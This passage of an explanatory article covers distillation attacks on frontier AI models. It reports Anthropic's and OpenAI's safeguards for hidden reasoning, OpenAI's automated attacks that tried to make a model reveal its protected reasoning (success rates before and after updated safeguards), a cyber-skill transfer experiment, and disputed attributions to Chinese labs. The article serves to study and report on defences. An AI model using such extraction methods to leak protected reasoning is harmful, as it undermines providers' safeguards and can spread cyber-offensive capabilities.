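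These measures also cost the providers money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from the networks it blocked.

### How well the new protections work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that the figure refers to hidden reasoning tokens. Anthropic measured this on its own platform and can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured amount would fall whether some distillers stopped, avoided detection or moved to another provider.

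OpenAI instead used a controlled test, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November). Automated attackers tried to make a model reveal its protected reasoning and adapted their approach to its replies. They had only the information an outside user would have. The table gives their average success rate, pooled over six attacker models.

| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
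|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker can choose the easier target, so the most useful comparison is between the highest figure in each column, 54.0 and 0.9 per cent. At those rates, collecting 10,000 traces would once have taken about 19,000 attempts and would now take about 1.1 million, which is still far fewer than the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. The protection therefore depends on OpenAI noticing the failed attempts and closing the accounts before the attacker collects enough traces.

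The test doesn't show whether the model or the safeguards made the difference, because OpenAI compared systems that differed in both. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and human attackers may find approaches that its automated ones missed. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for legitimate requests that the new safeguards wrongly block. That figure matters because a system that refused nearly everything would also score well against attackers.

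### What a student learns from the full traces

Both companies argue that distillation is unfair and also dangerous, because a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI was particularly concerned that a student model trained on harmless programming and security work might learn skills that also help in cyberattacks, and it tested how much hidden reasoning adds to that risk.

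The teacher was a model of the same class as Astra, working on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same pre-trained model. One student's training data included what a customer would see, which was the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. The other's included the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning, testing them before and after on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test.

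The table gives the scores that 日本時事新聞 took from OpenAI's charts. The token budget is the amount of output, weighted by type, that each student could use.

| Test | Stage | Token budget | Student with summaries | Student with full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum, about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Maximum, about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
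| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum, about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Maximum, about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. Afterwards, according to OKDIARIO, it did better only with the largest computation budget, and the student trained on summaries did better with smaller ones. This is possibly because the full traces taught the student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish.

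OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber abilities. The results support this for an attacker who can run long computations, but they also show that an attacker can gain a lot without the traces. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student with summaries by 29 points, while the full traces gave an advantage of only about eight points at the end. Javaheri and colleagues had similarly found that reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage from moderate distillation defences. OpenAI plans to repeat the study with other students and training methods, which is necessary because the published comparison used a single student model.

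### What outsiders can check

According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. By September, OpenAI had attributed a core cluster of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. In that attribution, OpenAI didn't say that the company ordered the campaign, and it wasn't sure whether all the operators belonged to a single group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) observes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

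Anthropic claimed that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claim.

Anthropic has said more about its methods. It expressed high confidence in its February attributions, which it based on network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It says the technical data led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but they have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since they would show extractors what to hide.

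The accusers also have political interests. Anthropic used its February post to defend US export controls on chips, arguing that Chinese progress depended in significant part on American models and so didn't prove that the controls had failed. OpenAI said in November that it supported tighter chip controls and a law allowing the government to identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities. Their accusations may still be accurate, and both companies have commercial reasons to stop distillation regardless of government policy.

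### How much distillation explains

AI companies other than the accused also use distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique and says that using closed APIs for it has always been a grey area. The newsletter's author says the Olmo models, which he helped build, learned partly from closed models. He also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had been distilling from OpenAI. This came out during the trial between Musk and OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about it, he began his answer with what AI companies generally do.

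Critics have also pointed to the American developers' own use of other people's work. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries for training. This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is irrelevant to whether someone opened 24,000 false accounts.

It is harder to determine how much these campaigns contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. They could be right even if distillation contributed only a little to the model's ability.

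How much a model gains from distillation depends on the kind of data as well as the number of exchanges. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations, and the models learned its style but little of its knowledge. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek look too few to form the core of a leading model. But Zhang and colleagues later raised a small model's accuracy on competition mathematics by more than 17 points with only 10,000 reasoning traces, so a modest amount of the right data can greatly improve a particular skill. Answers that grade a student model's work may be even more valuable.

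A company could measure how much the distilled data contributed by training the same model twice, once with that data and once without it. Only the accused companies have what they would need to do this for their own models.
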